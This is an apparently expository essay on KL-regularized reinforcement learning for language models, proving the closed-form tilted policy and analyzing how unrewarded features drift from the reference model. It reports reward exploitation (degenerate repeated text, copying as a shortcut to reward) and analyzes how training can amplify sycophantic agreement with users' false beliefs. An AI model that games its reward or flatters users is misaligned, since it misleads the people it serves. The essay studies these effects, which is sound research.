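# KL-regularized policies in closed form, and what behavior the reward ignores inherits from the reference model

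## The training objective and the question of unrewarded behavior

KL-regularized reinforcement learning adjusts a language model after its initial training. It raises the average score that a reward function assigns to the model's responses, while penalizing movement away from a fixed earlier version of the model. Developers use it to make models follow instructions, suit human preferences, and solve math and programming problems. A reward scores only some properties of a response. For example, a check on the final answer to an algebra problem does not assess the solution's tone, language or method. The mathematics of the penalty bears directly on how training affects these unscored properties, which is a separate question from whether training raises the score.

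### Policies and rewards

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) given the text so far. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a response y to a prompt x gives the probability of the whole response, π(y|x). In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions, so a language model is a policy whose actions are responses.

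*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) explains how the general theory of reinforcement learning becomes simpler for language models. A robot or a game-playing program acts many times in an environment that changes as it acts. In the standard language-model setup, the prompt comes from a dataset, the complete response counts as one action, and the reward is usually a single number for that response. The language model can also already write fluent text on most subjects when this stage begins, whereas classical reinforcement learning starts with a random policy, which has nothing worth keeping.

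The reward function r(x, y) commonly comes from one of two sources. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), it is a second model trained to predict human preferences. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI gave an early demonstration in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). They showed people four continuations of the same text, asked which was best, and trained a reward model to predict the choice. They then trained a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters to produce text that the reward model scored highly. About 5,000 human comparisons were enough for simple styles, such as cheerful or vividly descriptive prose. For summarization they used 60,000.

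The other source is an automatic check. A program compares a final answer with the known solution, or runs the code that the model wrote, and typically returns 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Training on these results is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Many training recipes combine the two sources. In Lambert's outline of the openly documented Tülu 3 recipe, developers first train on about a million example answers, then on about a million preference pairs, and finally run RLVR on roughly 10,000 prompts. DeepSeek relied much more on RLVR to train its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, and ran it until performance stopped improving.

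### Measuring divergence from the reference model

The penalty measures distance from a fixed reference model, π_ref, which is usually the model at the start of reinforcement learning. When training has several stages, the reference for a late stage therefore already includes the changes from earlier stages, and behavior that is unchanged from the reference may still differ from the pretrained model's behavior.

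The measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ_y π(y|x) log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

The KL divergence is the average, over responses sampled from the trained policy, of the logarithm of how many times likelier each response is under the policy than under the reference model.

Suppose a prompt allows only two responses, A and B. The reference model gives each a probability of 0.5, and the trained policy gives A 0.9 and B 0.1. Using natural logarithms, the divergence is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368 nats. The divergence is never negative, and it would be zero if the policy had stayed at 0.5 and 0.5.

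The order of the two arguments matters, since swapping them in the example gives 0.511 instead of 0.368. The form with the trained policy first is called the reverse KL, and the swapped form is the forward KL. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) uses the same names. Reverse KL is the usual choice for language models, and "KL divergence" without qualification means reverse KL below. With this order, if the reference model gives a response zero probability, any policy that can produce it has an infinite penalty, so a policy with a finite penalty can never produce it (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026).

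### The objective

Training looks for the policy that maximizes

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π‖π_ref)

where E is the average over responses sampled from the policy, and both terms are averages over the prompts in the training set. The number β is the penalty weight. It works as an exchange rate, since it fixes how much extra reward has to come in to pay for one more nat of divergence.

In the two-response example, the best policy depends strongly on β. Let A have a reward of 1 and B a reward of 0. With β = 1, raising A's probability from 50 percent to 90 percent increases the objective only from 0.5 to 0.532, and raising it to 100 percent reduces the objective to 0.307. The best policy gives A about 73 percent. With β = 0.1, the KL penalty for the same changes is a tenth as large, and the best policy gives A about 99.995 percent.

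A value of β means little without the scale of the reward, because multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect on the best policy as dividing β by ten. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled their reward model so that its scores had mean 0 and variance 1 on the reference model's outputs, and used β = 0.1 for news summaries and 0.03 for summaries of Reddit posts. In their style experiments, they adjusted β during training to hold the divergence near a target of 6 nats for descriptive prose and 10 for cheerful prose. GX-Chen and colleagues give 0.001 as a commonly used value. With a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, that penalty is very weak, because the gain from turning a certain failure into a certain pass would offset a divergence of up to 1,000 nats.

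### What goes wrong without the penalty

Researchers usually include the penalty because a learned reward contains errors. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another textbook, says that a policy that maximizes the learned reward alone may exploit those errors. The reward model learned from ordinary text, and its scores become unreliable on text unlike its training data. The penalty keeps the policy mostly on text where the scores are still reliable.

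Ziegler and colleagues had another reason for using the KL term, and it is more relevant to unscored behavior. In the style experiments, they asked people to judge style and relied on the KL term to keep the text coherent and on topic. In effect, they deliberately left coherence out of the reward and expected the reference model to supply it.

In one experiment without the KL penalty, the reward came from a classifier of positive and negative product reviews. Given a passage from a romance, the model produced a string of words ending in "easily easily easily!", and a second sample for the same passage was identical. Replacing the penalty with an entropy bonus, which rewards a policy for spreading its probability widely, also produced gibberish, evidently because the bonus doesn't keep the policy close to a model that writes English.

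A bug in the same project provides similar evidence. It reversed the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty, and the resulting model learned to produce the worst-rated content, which under the labeling instructions meant sexually explicit text, but it still wrote natural language.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) argue in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that maximizing reward alone would damage a language model even if the reward were perfect. If one response has the highest reward, the policy with the highest average reward produces that response every time. They call this distribution collapse. Better exploration would not prevent it, because the collapsed policy is the correct solution to the problem as stated. If several responses tie for the highest reward, an optimal policy puts all its probability on them, but reward maximization alone does not determine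 how to divide that probability among them.

Ties are normal with a pass/fail reward, since every correct response earns exactly 1, but unusual with a learned reward, which returns finely graded scores. In *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, Dymetman (2026) explains that any policy that always answers correctly has an average reward of 1, whether it repeats a single correct answer forever or uses all of them. Many different policies therefore maximize the objective equally.

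Dymetman's toy example has five possible outputs, and the reference model gives them probabilities 0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25 and 0.25. The first three outputs are correct. The table compares the reference model with three policies that are always correct, and also lists the full objective at β = 0.1.

| Policy | Probabilities of the three correct outputs | Average reward | KL divergence | Reward − 0.1 × KL |
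|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.10, 0.22, 0.18 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.500 |
| First output only | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 2.303 | 0.770 |
| Equal shares | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1 | 0.745 | 0.925 |
| Reference proportions | 0.20, 0.44, 0.36 | 1 | 0.693 | 0.931 |

The last three rows have the same average reward. With the penalty included, the policy that keeps the correct outputs in the reference model's proportions scores highest. Lowering β to 0.001 preserves the ranking, but that policy's lead over repeating one output shrinks from 0.161 to about 0.0016. Some recent RLVR recipes leave out the penalty, which sets β to 0 and removes the gap.

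The unpenalized objective is flat over much more than which answer the model gives. If the checker reads only the final number, correct solutions earn the same reward whether they are in English or French, terse or chatty. The objective therefore gives the model no reason to keep or drop the reference model's habits of language or style.

### Russell's claim about omitted variables

The computer scientist Stuart Russell gave a well-known warning about variables that an objective leaves out in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), a comment on Edge.org in a discussion of Lanier's *The Myth Of AI* (2014). He considered a system that optimizes a function of n variables when the objective depends on only k of them, with k smaller than n. Such a system, he wrote, "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values", and the solution may be highly undesirable if one of those variables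 is something people care about. He compared this to the story of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for.

Russell qualifies his claim with "often". It holds in many cases but might fail in others. Suppose a delivery driver earns a bonus only for arriving early. Fuel consumption doesn't affect the bonus, but it will rise because driving faster burns more fuel. The choice of radio station doesn't affect the bonus either, and the driver has no incentive to change it. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a reply to Russell, argues that his claim is likely true when optimization drives the scored variables to unusual values, but might not hold when they only need to reach plausible ones.

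Language models trained with a KL penalty can show the fuel-consumption pattern. The summarization models of Ziegler and colleagues learned to copy from the articles, although the instructions told labelers to penalize inaccurate summaries and did not mention copying. Before reinforcement learning, the model opened its summary with the article's first three words in 10 percent of news articles. Afterwards it did so in 78 percent, and it copied whole sentences 98 percent of the time. The penalty was on throughout, at β = 0.1. Copying earned reward even though the instructions didn't ask for it. Copied sentences are usually true (Ziegler and colleagues judged 29 of 30 such summaries accurate, against 6 of 30 before training), and the researchers suspected that some labelers used copying as a quick sign of accuracy.

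Whether training rewards a property depends on the number it actually uses as the reward, not on the instructions or the designer's intentions. A property of a response is a reward-neutral feature if it can vary without changing that number when the scored properties are fixed. For example, if a checker reads only the final answer, the language of a solution is reward-neutral provided the model is equally likely to get the answer right in either language. If the model reasons better in English, English responses receive a higher average reward, so training tends to favor English. Among correct responses, however, language is still reward-neutral.

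Changing a feature of this kind does not change the unpenalized objective, so Russell's argument from trade-offs does not apply. Only the KL penalty distinguishes one setting of the feature from another. GX-Chen and colleagues report that, at the exact optimum, any two responses with equal reward keep the ratio of probabilities they had under the reference model. A real training run may stop short of that optimum or use a penalty that differs from the one in the formula, and in either case the ratio could change.

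## Proof of the closed form

For each prompt, the KL-penalized objective has exactly one best policy:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The tilted policy's probability for a response y to a prompt x is the reference model's probability times exp(r(x, y)/β), divided by Z(x). Here r is the reward, and Z(x) is a single number, the same for every response to x, that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Two responses to x with equal reward have the same multiplier, so the ratio of their probabilities is the same as under the reference model.

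### Rewriting the objective

Fix a prompt and leave x out of the notation. The objective is

J(π) = Σ_y π(y) r(y) − β Σ_y π(y) log [π(y) / π_ref(y)]

The reward r(y) equals β log exp(r(y)/β), so both sums fit under a single logarithm:

J(π) = −β Σ_y π(y) log [π(y) / (π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β))]

This is almost a KL divergence. The only obstacle is that the terms π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) don't add up to 1. They add up to

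Z = Σ_y π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)

which is the average of exp(r/β) over the reference model's responses. Dividing each term by Z produces π*, so each term equals Z π*(y). Substitute that, and log Z comes out of the sum as a constant:

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π‖π*)

The policy now appears only in the last term. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. This follows from the inequality log t ≤ t − 1, which is an equality only at t = 1, by setting t = π*(y)/π(y) and averaging over π. The maximum of the objective is therefore β log Z, and π* is the only policy that reaches it.

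In *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, Dymetman (2026) derives the same result without calculus, using one identity and the fact that KL divergences are nonnegative.

The rewritten objective also shows that any other policy π scores exactly β KL(π‖π*) below the optimum. In the previous section's five-output example, the policy that always repeated the first output scored 0.161 below the optimum at β = 0.1, so its KL divergence from π* is 0.161/0.1 = 1.61 nats.

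### When the proof applies

The closed form requires Z to be finite. This always holds when the vocabulary is fixed and responses have a maximum length, as *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Zhang, 2026) assumes. It also holds when the reward has an upper bound. If neither condition is met, the formula can fail. Suppose the reference model writes a response of n tokens with probability 1/2^n, and the reward is n. Then Z is finite only if β is above about 1.44. With a smaller β, the reward grows faster with length than the penalty does, so there is no best policy.

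Like any policy with a finite penalty, π* never produces a response that has zero probability under the reference model. *Linear reinforcement learning in planning, grid fields, and cognitive control*, which uses the same kind of objective to model planning in the brain, explicitly requires this. A language model's output layer gives every token a nonzero probability, so exact zeros arise mainly when the sampling software cuts off unlikely tokens.

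The proof also allows the policy to be any probability distribution, chosen separately for each prompt. A real network can represent only some of these distributions. The identity still holds for them, so the best policy the network can represent is the one with the smallest KL(π‖π*), but it may be quite different from π*.

### An example with three outputs

Suppose the prompt is "What is 7 × 8?" and the reference model gives only three answers. A reward model gives higher scores to correct answers, and higher still if they are in a sentence.

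| Response | Reward | Reference | π* at β = 10 | π* at β = 1 | π* at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "56" | 1 | 20% | 20.7% | 20.7% | 0.005% |
| "It's 56" | 2 | 20% | 22.9% | 56.4% | 99.995% |
| "It's 54" | 0 | 60% | 56.3% | 22.9% | under 0.001% |

At β = 1, the multipliers are e = 2.718 for "56", e² = 7.389 for "It's 56" and 1 for "It's 54". Multiplying them by the reference probabilities gives 0.544, 1.478 and 0.600. These add up to Z = 2.621, and dividing by Z gives the percentages in the table. The average reward rises from 0.6 to 1.335, and the KL divergence from the reference model is 0.371 nats, so the objective is 1.335 − 0.371 = 0.964, which equals log Z.

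The answer "56" hardly moves at β = 1. Taking logarithms of the formula explains why:

β log [π*(y) / π_ref(y)] = r(y) − β log Z

A response becomes more likely only if its reward exceeds β log Z, which is 0.964 here, so a reward of 1 is just above this threshold. Zhang shows that the threshold equals the reference model's average reward plus β KL(π_ref‖π*). It is therefore at least as high as the average reward, and a response with an above-average reward can still become less likely.

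The threshold also moves with β. As β falls from 10, the probability of "56" first rises to about 22 percent, near β = 2, and then drops toward zero as probability shifts to "It's 56", which has a higher reward. Weakening the penalty can therefore first raise the probability of a response with a middling reward and then nearly eliminate it.

### The same policy, token by token

A language model chooses one token at a time, so it helps to know what π* does at each step. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) notes that penalizing divergence at every step is equivalent to penalizing it over the full sequence, as long as later steps count as much as earlier ones.

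The reward is harder, because it arrives only at the end. Let s be the prompt and the text so far, and define

V(s) = β log E_ref[exp(r/β) | s]

where the average is over the ways the reference model might finish the response. To find how likely π* is to begin with s, add up the probabilities of all the responses that begin that way. The total is π_ref(s) exp(V(s)/β)/Z. Dividing the total for s followed by a token a by the total for s alone gives the next-token probability:

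π*(a|s) = π_ref(a|s) exp((V(sa) − V(s))/β)

So the tilted policy multiplies each of the reference model's next-token probabilities by exp((V_after − V_before)/β). V is β log Z at the start of the response and equals the reward at the end. Multiplying these factors over the whole response cancels the intermediate values, leaving the sequence-level formula.

In the example, with "It's" treated as one token and β still 1, V is 0.964 before the first token, 1 after "56" and 0.954 after "It's". The first-token probability of "It's" therefore barely falls, from 80 to 79.3 percent. After "It's", the probability of "56" rises from 25 to 71.1 percent. Multiplying 0.793 by 0.711 gives 56.4 percent, as in the table.

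V differs from the ordinary expected reward, which is the average reward when the reference model finishes the response. That average is only 0.5 after "It's", against 1 after "56". Using these averages in place of V would cut "It's" to 70.8 percent. But π* also changes the token after "It's", so beginning that way is nearly as good as answering "56" at once. Zhang notes more generally that exponentiating the reference model's ordinary values defines a policy that usually doesn't match the sequence-level optimum.

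V therefore depends on every possible continuation, and no rule can compute it from the next-token probabilities alone. Tomihari and Sato (2026), in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, prove this for a reward equal to the response's log-probability under the reference model. In that case π* raises each response's reference probability to the power 1 + 1/β and rescales. An approximation that takes less compute is to apply the same power to each token separately, which is ordinary temperature sampling.

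Temperature sampling and the tilted policy can differ widely. Suppose two opening tokens are equally likely, and the first has one certain continuation while the second has ten equally likely ones. At β = 1, temperature sampling still gives each token a probability of 50 percent. The tilted policy gives the first token 91 percent, because each full response starting with the second token is only a tenth as likely as the one starting with the first.

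The proof needs another adjustment for agents that use tools. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) repeats the equivalence proof for the whole sequence of states an agent passes through. Suppose the agent's only option is to call a search tool that works half the time, with a reward of 1 if it works. Tilting whole sequences at β = 1 would raise the chance of a working search to 73 percent, which no policy can achieve. Zhang avoids this by first averaging over the tool's possible outputs, then tilting only the tokens the model chooses.

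### Very large and very small β

As β grows, exp(r/β) approaches 1 for every response, and π* converges to the reference model. The value β log Z falls toward the reference model's average reward.

As β shrinks toward zero, π* concentrates on the response with the highest reward. If several responses tie, π* approaches the reference model restricted to those responses, with their relative probabilities unchanged.

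A pass/fail reward makes everything explicit. Let A be the probability that the reference model answers correctly. Then Z = (1 − A) + A exp(1/β), and the odds of a correct answer under π* are the reference odds times exp(1/β). At β = 1, a model that is right 30 percent of the time becomes right 54 percent of the time. As β goes to zero, accuracy goes to 100 percent, and the limit is the filtered model:

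π_filtered(y) = π_ref(y)/A if y is correct, and 0 otherwise

One can sample from it without any training, by drawing responses from the reference model and discarding the wrong ones.

The filtered model is also the cheapest way to be always right. For any policy q that gives only correct answers, π_ref(y) equals A π_filtered(y) on everything q can produce, so

KL(q‖π_ref) = KL(q‖π_filtered) + log(1/A)

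The first term is zero only if q is the filtered model. The minimum KL divergence from the reference model at perfect accuracy is therefore −log A, which is 1.2 nats at A = 0.3 and 13.8 nats at A = 10⁻⁶. Reducing the reference model's accuracy A by a factor of ten adds only 2.3 nats.

The next table combines this cost with formulas from Dymetman's paper on binary rewards, which connect β to accuracy.

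| Reference accuracy A | KL cost of the filtered model | β at which π* is 90% accurate | Accuracy of π* at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 nats | 0.45 | 99.995% |
| 0.3 | 1.20 nats | 0.33 | 99.99% |
| 0.1 | 2.30 nats | 0.23 | 99.96% |
| 0.000001 | 13.8 nats | 0.062 | 2.2% |

The same β can thus give near-perfect accuracy on an easy prompt and almost none on a very hard one. Dymetman suggests choosing a target accuracy instead and calculating β from it, which requires an estimate of A. At β = 0.001, the optimal policy is almost always right even on the one-in-a-million prompt. But this describes only the optimum, and a training run would need about a million samples on that prompt to find its first correct answer.

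Dymetman proves that each response's probability under the tilted policy converges to its probability under the filtered model. The total variation distance between the two policies and the forward KL, KL(π_filtered‖π*), also go to zero. The total variation distance is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two policies give to any set of responses. It equals the tilted policy's error rate, which is about 0.000045 at A = 0.5 and β = 0.1.

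The reverse KL, KL(π*‖π_filtered), is infinite at every positive β because π* gives wrong answers some probability and the filtered model gives them none. The forward KL, KL(π_filtered‖π*), is finite. The training penalty uses the reverse KL, so it can be infinite even when samples from the two policies are practically indistinguishable. The filtered model therefore can't replace the reference model in that penalty, since any ordinary language model would start training with an infinite penalty.

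Setting β to exactly zero is different from taking the limit, because it brings back the tie among always-correct policies.

The filtered model follows Bayes' rule at each token, multiplying the token's reference probability by the ratio of the chance of eventual success after the token to the chance before it. If a step in a solution raises the reference model's chance of success from 30 to 60 percent, the filtered model takes that step twice as often as the reference model does.

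One way to estimate these probabilities is to give the model a hint, which can sometimes approximate the conditioning in the formula but has to be checked case by case. *Privileged Likelihood is not Automatically Value* (Nguyen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of this with gpt-oss-20b on competition math, scoring each token by how much likelier it was after a helpful explanation than after a misleading one. If the two explanations had the same effect as knowing that the solution would succeed or fail, then by Bayes' rule the score would rank tokens by their chance of success. The scores separated correct from incorrect solutions about as well as guessing (an AUC of 0.505, where 0.5 is chance). Training with them reached 24 to 34 percent accuracy, compared with 64 percent when training used the final result alone. In a biology task where Qwen3-8B saw the correct answer, similar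 scores did track success, with AUCs of 0.81 to 0.92.

### From statistical physics to language models

The formula is much older than language models. In statistical physics, the Gibbs or Boltzmann distribution gives each state a probability proportional to exp(−energy/temperature). Here, reward replaces negative energy and β replaces temperature.

Control theorists arrived at the same form in the 2000s. Emanuel Todorov studied problems in which a controller directly chooses the probabilities of a system's next state. The objective penalizes bad states and KL divergence from the "passive dynamics", meaning what the system would do if left alone. *A Unifying Framework for Linearly Solvable Control* (2012) explains why the KL penalty is needed. Without it, the best controller would always jump to the least-penalized state, much like a language model that repeats its highest-scoring response.

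Todorov's main device was a "desirability" function, which *Latent Kullback Leibler Control for Continuous-State Systems using Probabilistic Graphical Models* (2014) writes as z = exp(−v), where v is the expected future cost under the best control. For language models, the equivalent is exp(V/β). Its value before a token is the average of its values after the token, weighted by the reference model's probabilities, so the equation for the optimum is linear, whereas the usual equation for optimal control contains a maximum.

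Bert Kappen independently reached related results in 2005 using path integrals, a technique from physics. *On Entropy Regularized Path Integral Control for Trajectory Optimization* includes a theorem that optimizing step by step is equivalent to optimizing whole trajectories in this setting. The token-level and sequence-level formulas correspond in the same way.

Brian Ziebart's maximum-entropy reinforcement learning (2010) is the special case of KL regularization with a uniform reference. *Probabilistic design of optimal sequential decision-making algorithms in learning and control* (2022) notes the same link for Todorov's problems when the passive dynamics are uniform. An entropy bonus is thus a KL penalty toward a uniformly random policy. In a language model, it pulls the policy toward random tokens, which fits the gibberish Ziegler and colleagues got when they replaced their KL penalty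 with an entropy bonus.

According to Dymetman, researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered these results independently. One later use is direct preference optimization (2023), which inverts the formula to train on preferences without a separate reward model.

### The Bayesian reading

Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayes' rule. The reference model is the prior over responses, exp(r/β) is the evidence for each response, and π* is the posterior. Training is then variational inference, which approximates a posterior by finding the closest member of some family of distributions. On this view, a training run can fail either because the posterior was a bad target or because the trained policy ended up far from it.

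We can sample exactly from π* by drawing a response from the reference model and accepting it with probability exp((r − r_max)/β), where r_max is the highest reward. If we reject the response, we draw again. In the multiplication example at β = 1, we always accept "It's 56", and we accept "56" 37 percent of the time and "It's 54" 14 percent of the time.

One can think of acceptance as a noisy judge's report that the response is good, with β setting the amount of noise. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes the penalty in a similar way. A strong penalty gives a modest update, and a very weak one amounts to taking the observation as certain.

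The filtered model is the reference model's distribution conditioned on a real event, that the answer is correct. With a graded reward or a positive β, the event is invented. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, introduces a variable for whether a step is "optimal" and sets its probability to exp(r), which he concedes might seem "a peculiar and arbitrary choice". This choice leads to the right posterior, but the developer picks β, and nobody has measured how often a judge of the invented event would be wrong. *What is value* traces the idea of replacing reward with an observed variable to early work on turning control problems into inference problems.

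The prior is also unusual because it describes how often the reference model writes something, which needn't match how likely that thing is to be true. In the example, the reference model gives "It's 54" a probability of 60 percent, even though 7 × 8 is 56.

Repeated training also differs from Bayesian updating. Suppose a developer trains to the optimum, makes the result the new reference model, and trains to the optimum again with the same reward and β. The final policy is proportional to π_ref(y) exp(2r(y)/β), where π_ref is the original reference model. One round of training with β/2 would give the same policy. A Bayesian would update twice only on two independent pieces of evidence, but this procedure counts the same reward twice.

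Korbak and colleagues also argue that the Bayesian view better explains why the method works. Maximizing reward without a KL term makes language models degenerate, while methods that minimize a divergence without reinforcement learning work well. I think this is decent evidence that the divergence matters, but it doesn't show that a developer should want the posterior distribution. That depends on whether the reference model's behavior is worth keeping.

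They acknowledge that the Bayesian view gives little guidance on choosing β and doesn't yet explain why average reward in RLHF experiments rises roughly as the square root of the KL divergence. The tilted policy partly explains this pattern. If rewards under the reference model are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, π* at penalty weight β gains σ²/β in average reward and has a KL divergence of σ²/(2β²) from the reference model. The gain is therefore σ√(2 KL), which matches the observed pattern. For other reward distributions, the same relation holds approximately when β is large. However, it applies to optimal policies, and a policy partway through training may not be optimal.

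## What equal reward preserves and what it does not

The tilted policy keeps the reference model's probability ratio between responses with equal reward, but it can change how often a habit appears overall. If formal answers are correct more often than informal ones, training for correctness makes the model more formal, even though tone doesn't affect the reward.

### Defining neutrality

We fix a prompt x and again omit it from the notation. Let s(y) be the scored properties of a response y, meaning everything about it that affects the reward. For a checker that grades only the final answer, s(y) is either "correct" or "incorrect". The reward is a function r(s), so all responses with the same s get the same reward. A reward-neutral feature z(y), such as tone or language, can vary while s stays the same.

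We can also take s to be the reward itself, which puts responses with equal reward in the same group. The results below are therefore much more informative about pass/fail rewards than about learned rewards, where ties are rare and most groups contain only one response.

### Why the conditional distributions survive

Take all the responses that share some value of s. Within that group, the tilted policy gives a response y the probability

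π*(y|s) = [π_ref(y) exp(r(s)/β) / Z] / Σ_y′ [π_ref(y′) exp(r(s)/β) / Z] = π_ref(y|s)

where the sum runs over the group. The factor exp(r(s)/β)/Z is the same in every term, so it cancels. Adding up the responses that have a given feature gives π*(z|s) = π_ref(z|s). If 80 percent of the reference model's correct answers are formal, then 80 percent of the tilted policy's correct answers are formal, whatever the value of β.

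Another proof uses the chain rule for KL divergence, which splits the penalty into two parts:

KL(π‖π_ref) = KL(π_s‖π_ref,s) + Σ_s π(s) KL(π(·|s)‖π_ref(·|s))

Here π_s and π_ref,s are the distributions of s under the two models. The term with π_s measures how far the policy has changed the frequency of each group, and the sum measures how far it has rearranged probability inside the groups. The average reward depends only on π_s. Rearranging probability inside a group therefore adds to the penalty without raising the average reward, so the best policy doesn't do it.

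The chain rule also bounds the loss from a rearrangement. The shortfall from the optimum, β KL(π‖π*), is at least β times the average divergence inside the groups. Suppose the reference model uses two phrasings of the correct answer equally often, and an otherwise optimal policy that is almost always correct drops one of them. The loss is about β log 2, which is 0.069 at β = 0.1 but only 0.0007 at β = 0.001. The optimal policy preserves the reference model's proportions within each group exactly, but with a weak penalty, a policy can score within 0.001 of the optimum and still have lost one of the two phrasings.

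### How the overall share of a feature moves

The marginal distribution of a feature follows from adding up the tilted policy over all responses that have it:

π*(z) = π_ref(z) E_ref[exp(r/β) | z] / Z

A feature becomes more common exactly when the average of exp(r/β) over the reference model's responses with that feature is higher than Z, the average over all of that model's responses.

Suppose the reference model answers a question correctly 30 percent of the time. Its correct answers are formal 80 percent of the time, and its incorrect answers are formal 40 percent of the time. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. At β = 0.5, a correct answer has a multiplier of e² = 7.389 before normalization, and Z = 0.7 + 0.3 × 7.389 = 2.917.

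| Type of response | Reference model | π* at β = 0.5 | Limit as β → 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and formal | 24% | 60.8% | 80% |
| Correct and informal | 6% | 15.2% | 20% |
| Incorrect and formal | 28% | 9.6% | 0% |
| Incorrect and informal | 42% | 14.4% | 0% |
| All formal responses | 52% | 70.4% | 80% |

Among correct responses, formal answers outnumber informal ones four to one in every column. Among incorrect responses, the ratio of formal to informal is two to three in every column that has any. The overall formal share still rises from 52 to 70 percent because the policy gives many more correct answers, which are more often formal than incorrect ones.

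With a pass/fail reward, this kind of drift has a limit. The formal share can't rise above 80 percent, the share of correct answers that are formal. More generally, if the reference model is correct with probability A, no feature's share can grow by more than a factor of 1/A, which is 3.3 here. Hard prompts therefore leave far more room for drift than easy ones. If the reference model succeeds once in a million attempts, a quirk found in one response in a million could become universal, provided every correct response has it.

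The feature's marginal probability stays the same at every β only if the distribution of rewards is the same with and without the feature. In the example, correct and incorrect answers would have to be formal equally often.

### Sycophancy as a worked case

The same formula covers features that do affect the reward. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write it as a covariance. For any bounded quantity g that we can measure on a response,

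E*[g] − E_ref[g] = Cov_ref(g, exp(r/β)) / Z

If a yes/no feature has share p under the reference model, its share changes by p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀)/Z, where m₁ and m₀ are the averages of exp(r/β) with and without the feature. In the formality example, m₁ is 3.949 and m₀ is 1.799, so the share rises by 18.4 percentage points, as in the table.

Let g be 1 when a response agrees with a user's false belief and 0 when it corrects the user. When the penalty is strong, the change in the agreement rate is approximately Cov_ref(g, r)/β, so agreement rises if agreeing responses earn more on average than correcting ones and falls if they earn less. With a weaker penalty, a few very high scores can matter more than the averages. Suppose half of the reference model's responses correct the user and always earn 1. The other half agree, and of these 99 percent earn 0 and 1 percent earn 3. Agreeing responses earn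 only 0.03 on average, so someone comparing the averages would expect agreement to fall. It does fall at β = 1, from 50 to 30 percent, but at β = 0.3 it rises to 89 percent.

Shapira and colleagues also argue that amplification nearly disappears when the reference model almost always answers the same way whatever the user believes, because p(1 − p) is then close to zero. This is right when the penalty is strong, but such consistency does not prevent amplification in general. If only 1 percent of responses agreed in the example above, agreement would still reach 7 percent at β = 0.3 and nearly 100 percent at β = 0.1.

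To see how often real reward models favor agreement, researchers took factual questions, added a user's wrong suggestion or challenge, and instructed a model to write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each prompt. The agreeing responses had the higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40 percent of prompts. The researchers then sampled several responses per prompt and kept the one with the highest reward (best-of-N). This increased agreement on the prompts where the average reward favored it and decreased agreement on the others. The result supports the predicted direction of drift but doesn't test its size under KL-penalized training, because best-of-N reweights responses by reward rank and the researchers set the mix of agreeing and correcting responses themselves.

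The smallest correction that stops agreement from rising above its reference level is to subtract β log(m₁/m₀) from the reward of every agreeing response whenever m₁ is larger than m₀. In the formality example, the same correction applied to tone is 0.39, and it brings the formal share back to 52 percent. But the formal share among correct answers falls from 80 to 65 percent, and accuracy falls from 76 to 70 percent. When a feature is more common among correct answers, a developer who raises accuracy can keep either its overall share fixed or its shares among correct and incorrect answers fixed, but not both.

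### The Gaussian case

Pass/fail rewards have a ceiling, which limits how far a feature can drift. The result is different if the scored property is unbounded. Suppose the reward is s itself, and s and a feature z are jointly normal under the reference model. Multiplying the density of s by exp(s/β) and completing the square gives a normal density with the same variance and a mean higher by Var(s)/β.

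The conditional distribution of z given s does not change. For joint normal variables, the average of z at a given s is a straight line with slope Cov(s, z)/Var(s). The mean of z therefore moves by that slope times Var(s)/β, which is

Cov(s, z)/β

Suppose s and z each have a standard deviation of 1 and their correlation is 0.2. At β = 1, the mean of s rises by 1 and the mean of z by 0.2. At β = 0.1, they rise by 10 and 2, so the typical response has a higher z than about 98 percent of the reference model's responses. At β = 0.01, they rise by 100 and 20. The shift in z grows without limit as β shrinks, even though the reward does not depend on z and is only weakly correlated with it.

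Real responses don't follow a normal distribution that far out. For any distribution, as 1/β increases, the average of a feature changes at a rate equal to its covariance with the reward under the current tilted policy. *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) applies this identity to the share of difficult cases. For normal variables this covariance is constant, so the average drifts linearly in 1/β. In a real model, long answers might score better up to a point and worse beyond it, and the drift would then slow down or reverse. With a finite set of responses, the drift must eventually stop at whatever value of z the highest-scoring responses have.

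### The verdict on omitted variables

Both examples bear on Russell's warning that variables omitted from an objective often go to extreme values. The KL penalty depends on the probability of every response, so an objective that includes it omits no variable. Among responses with equal reward, the penalty pulls every unscored variable toward its distribution under the reference model, so Russell's warning does not describe how the optimal policy distributes probability among those responses.

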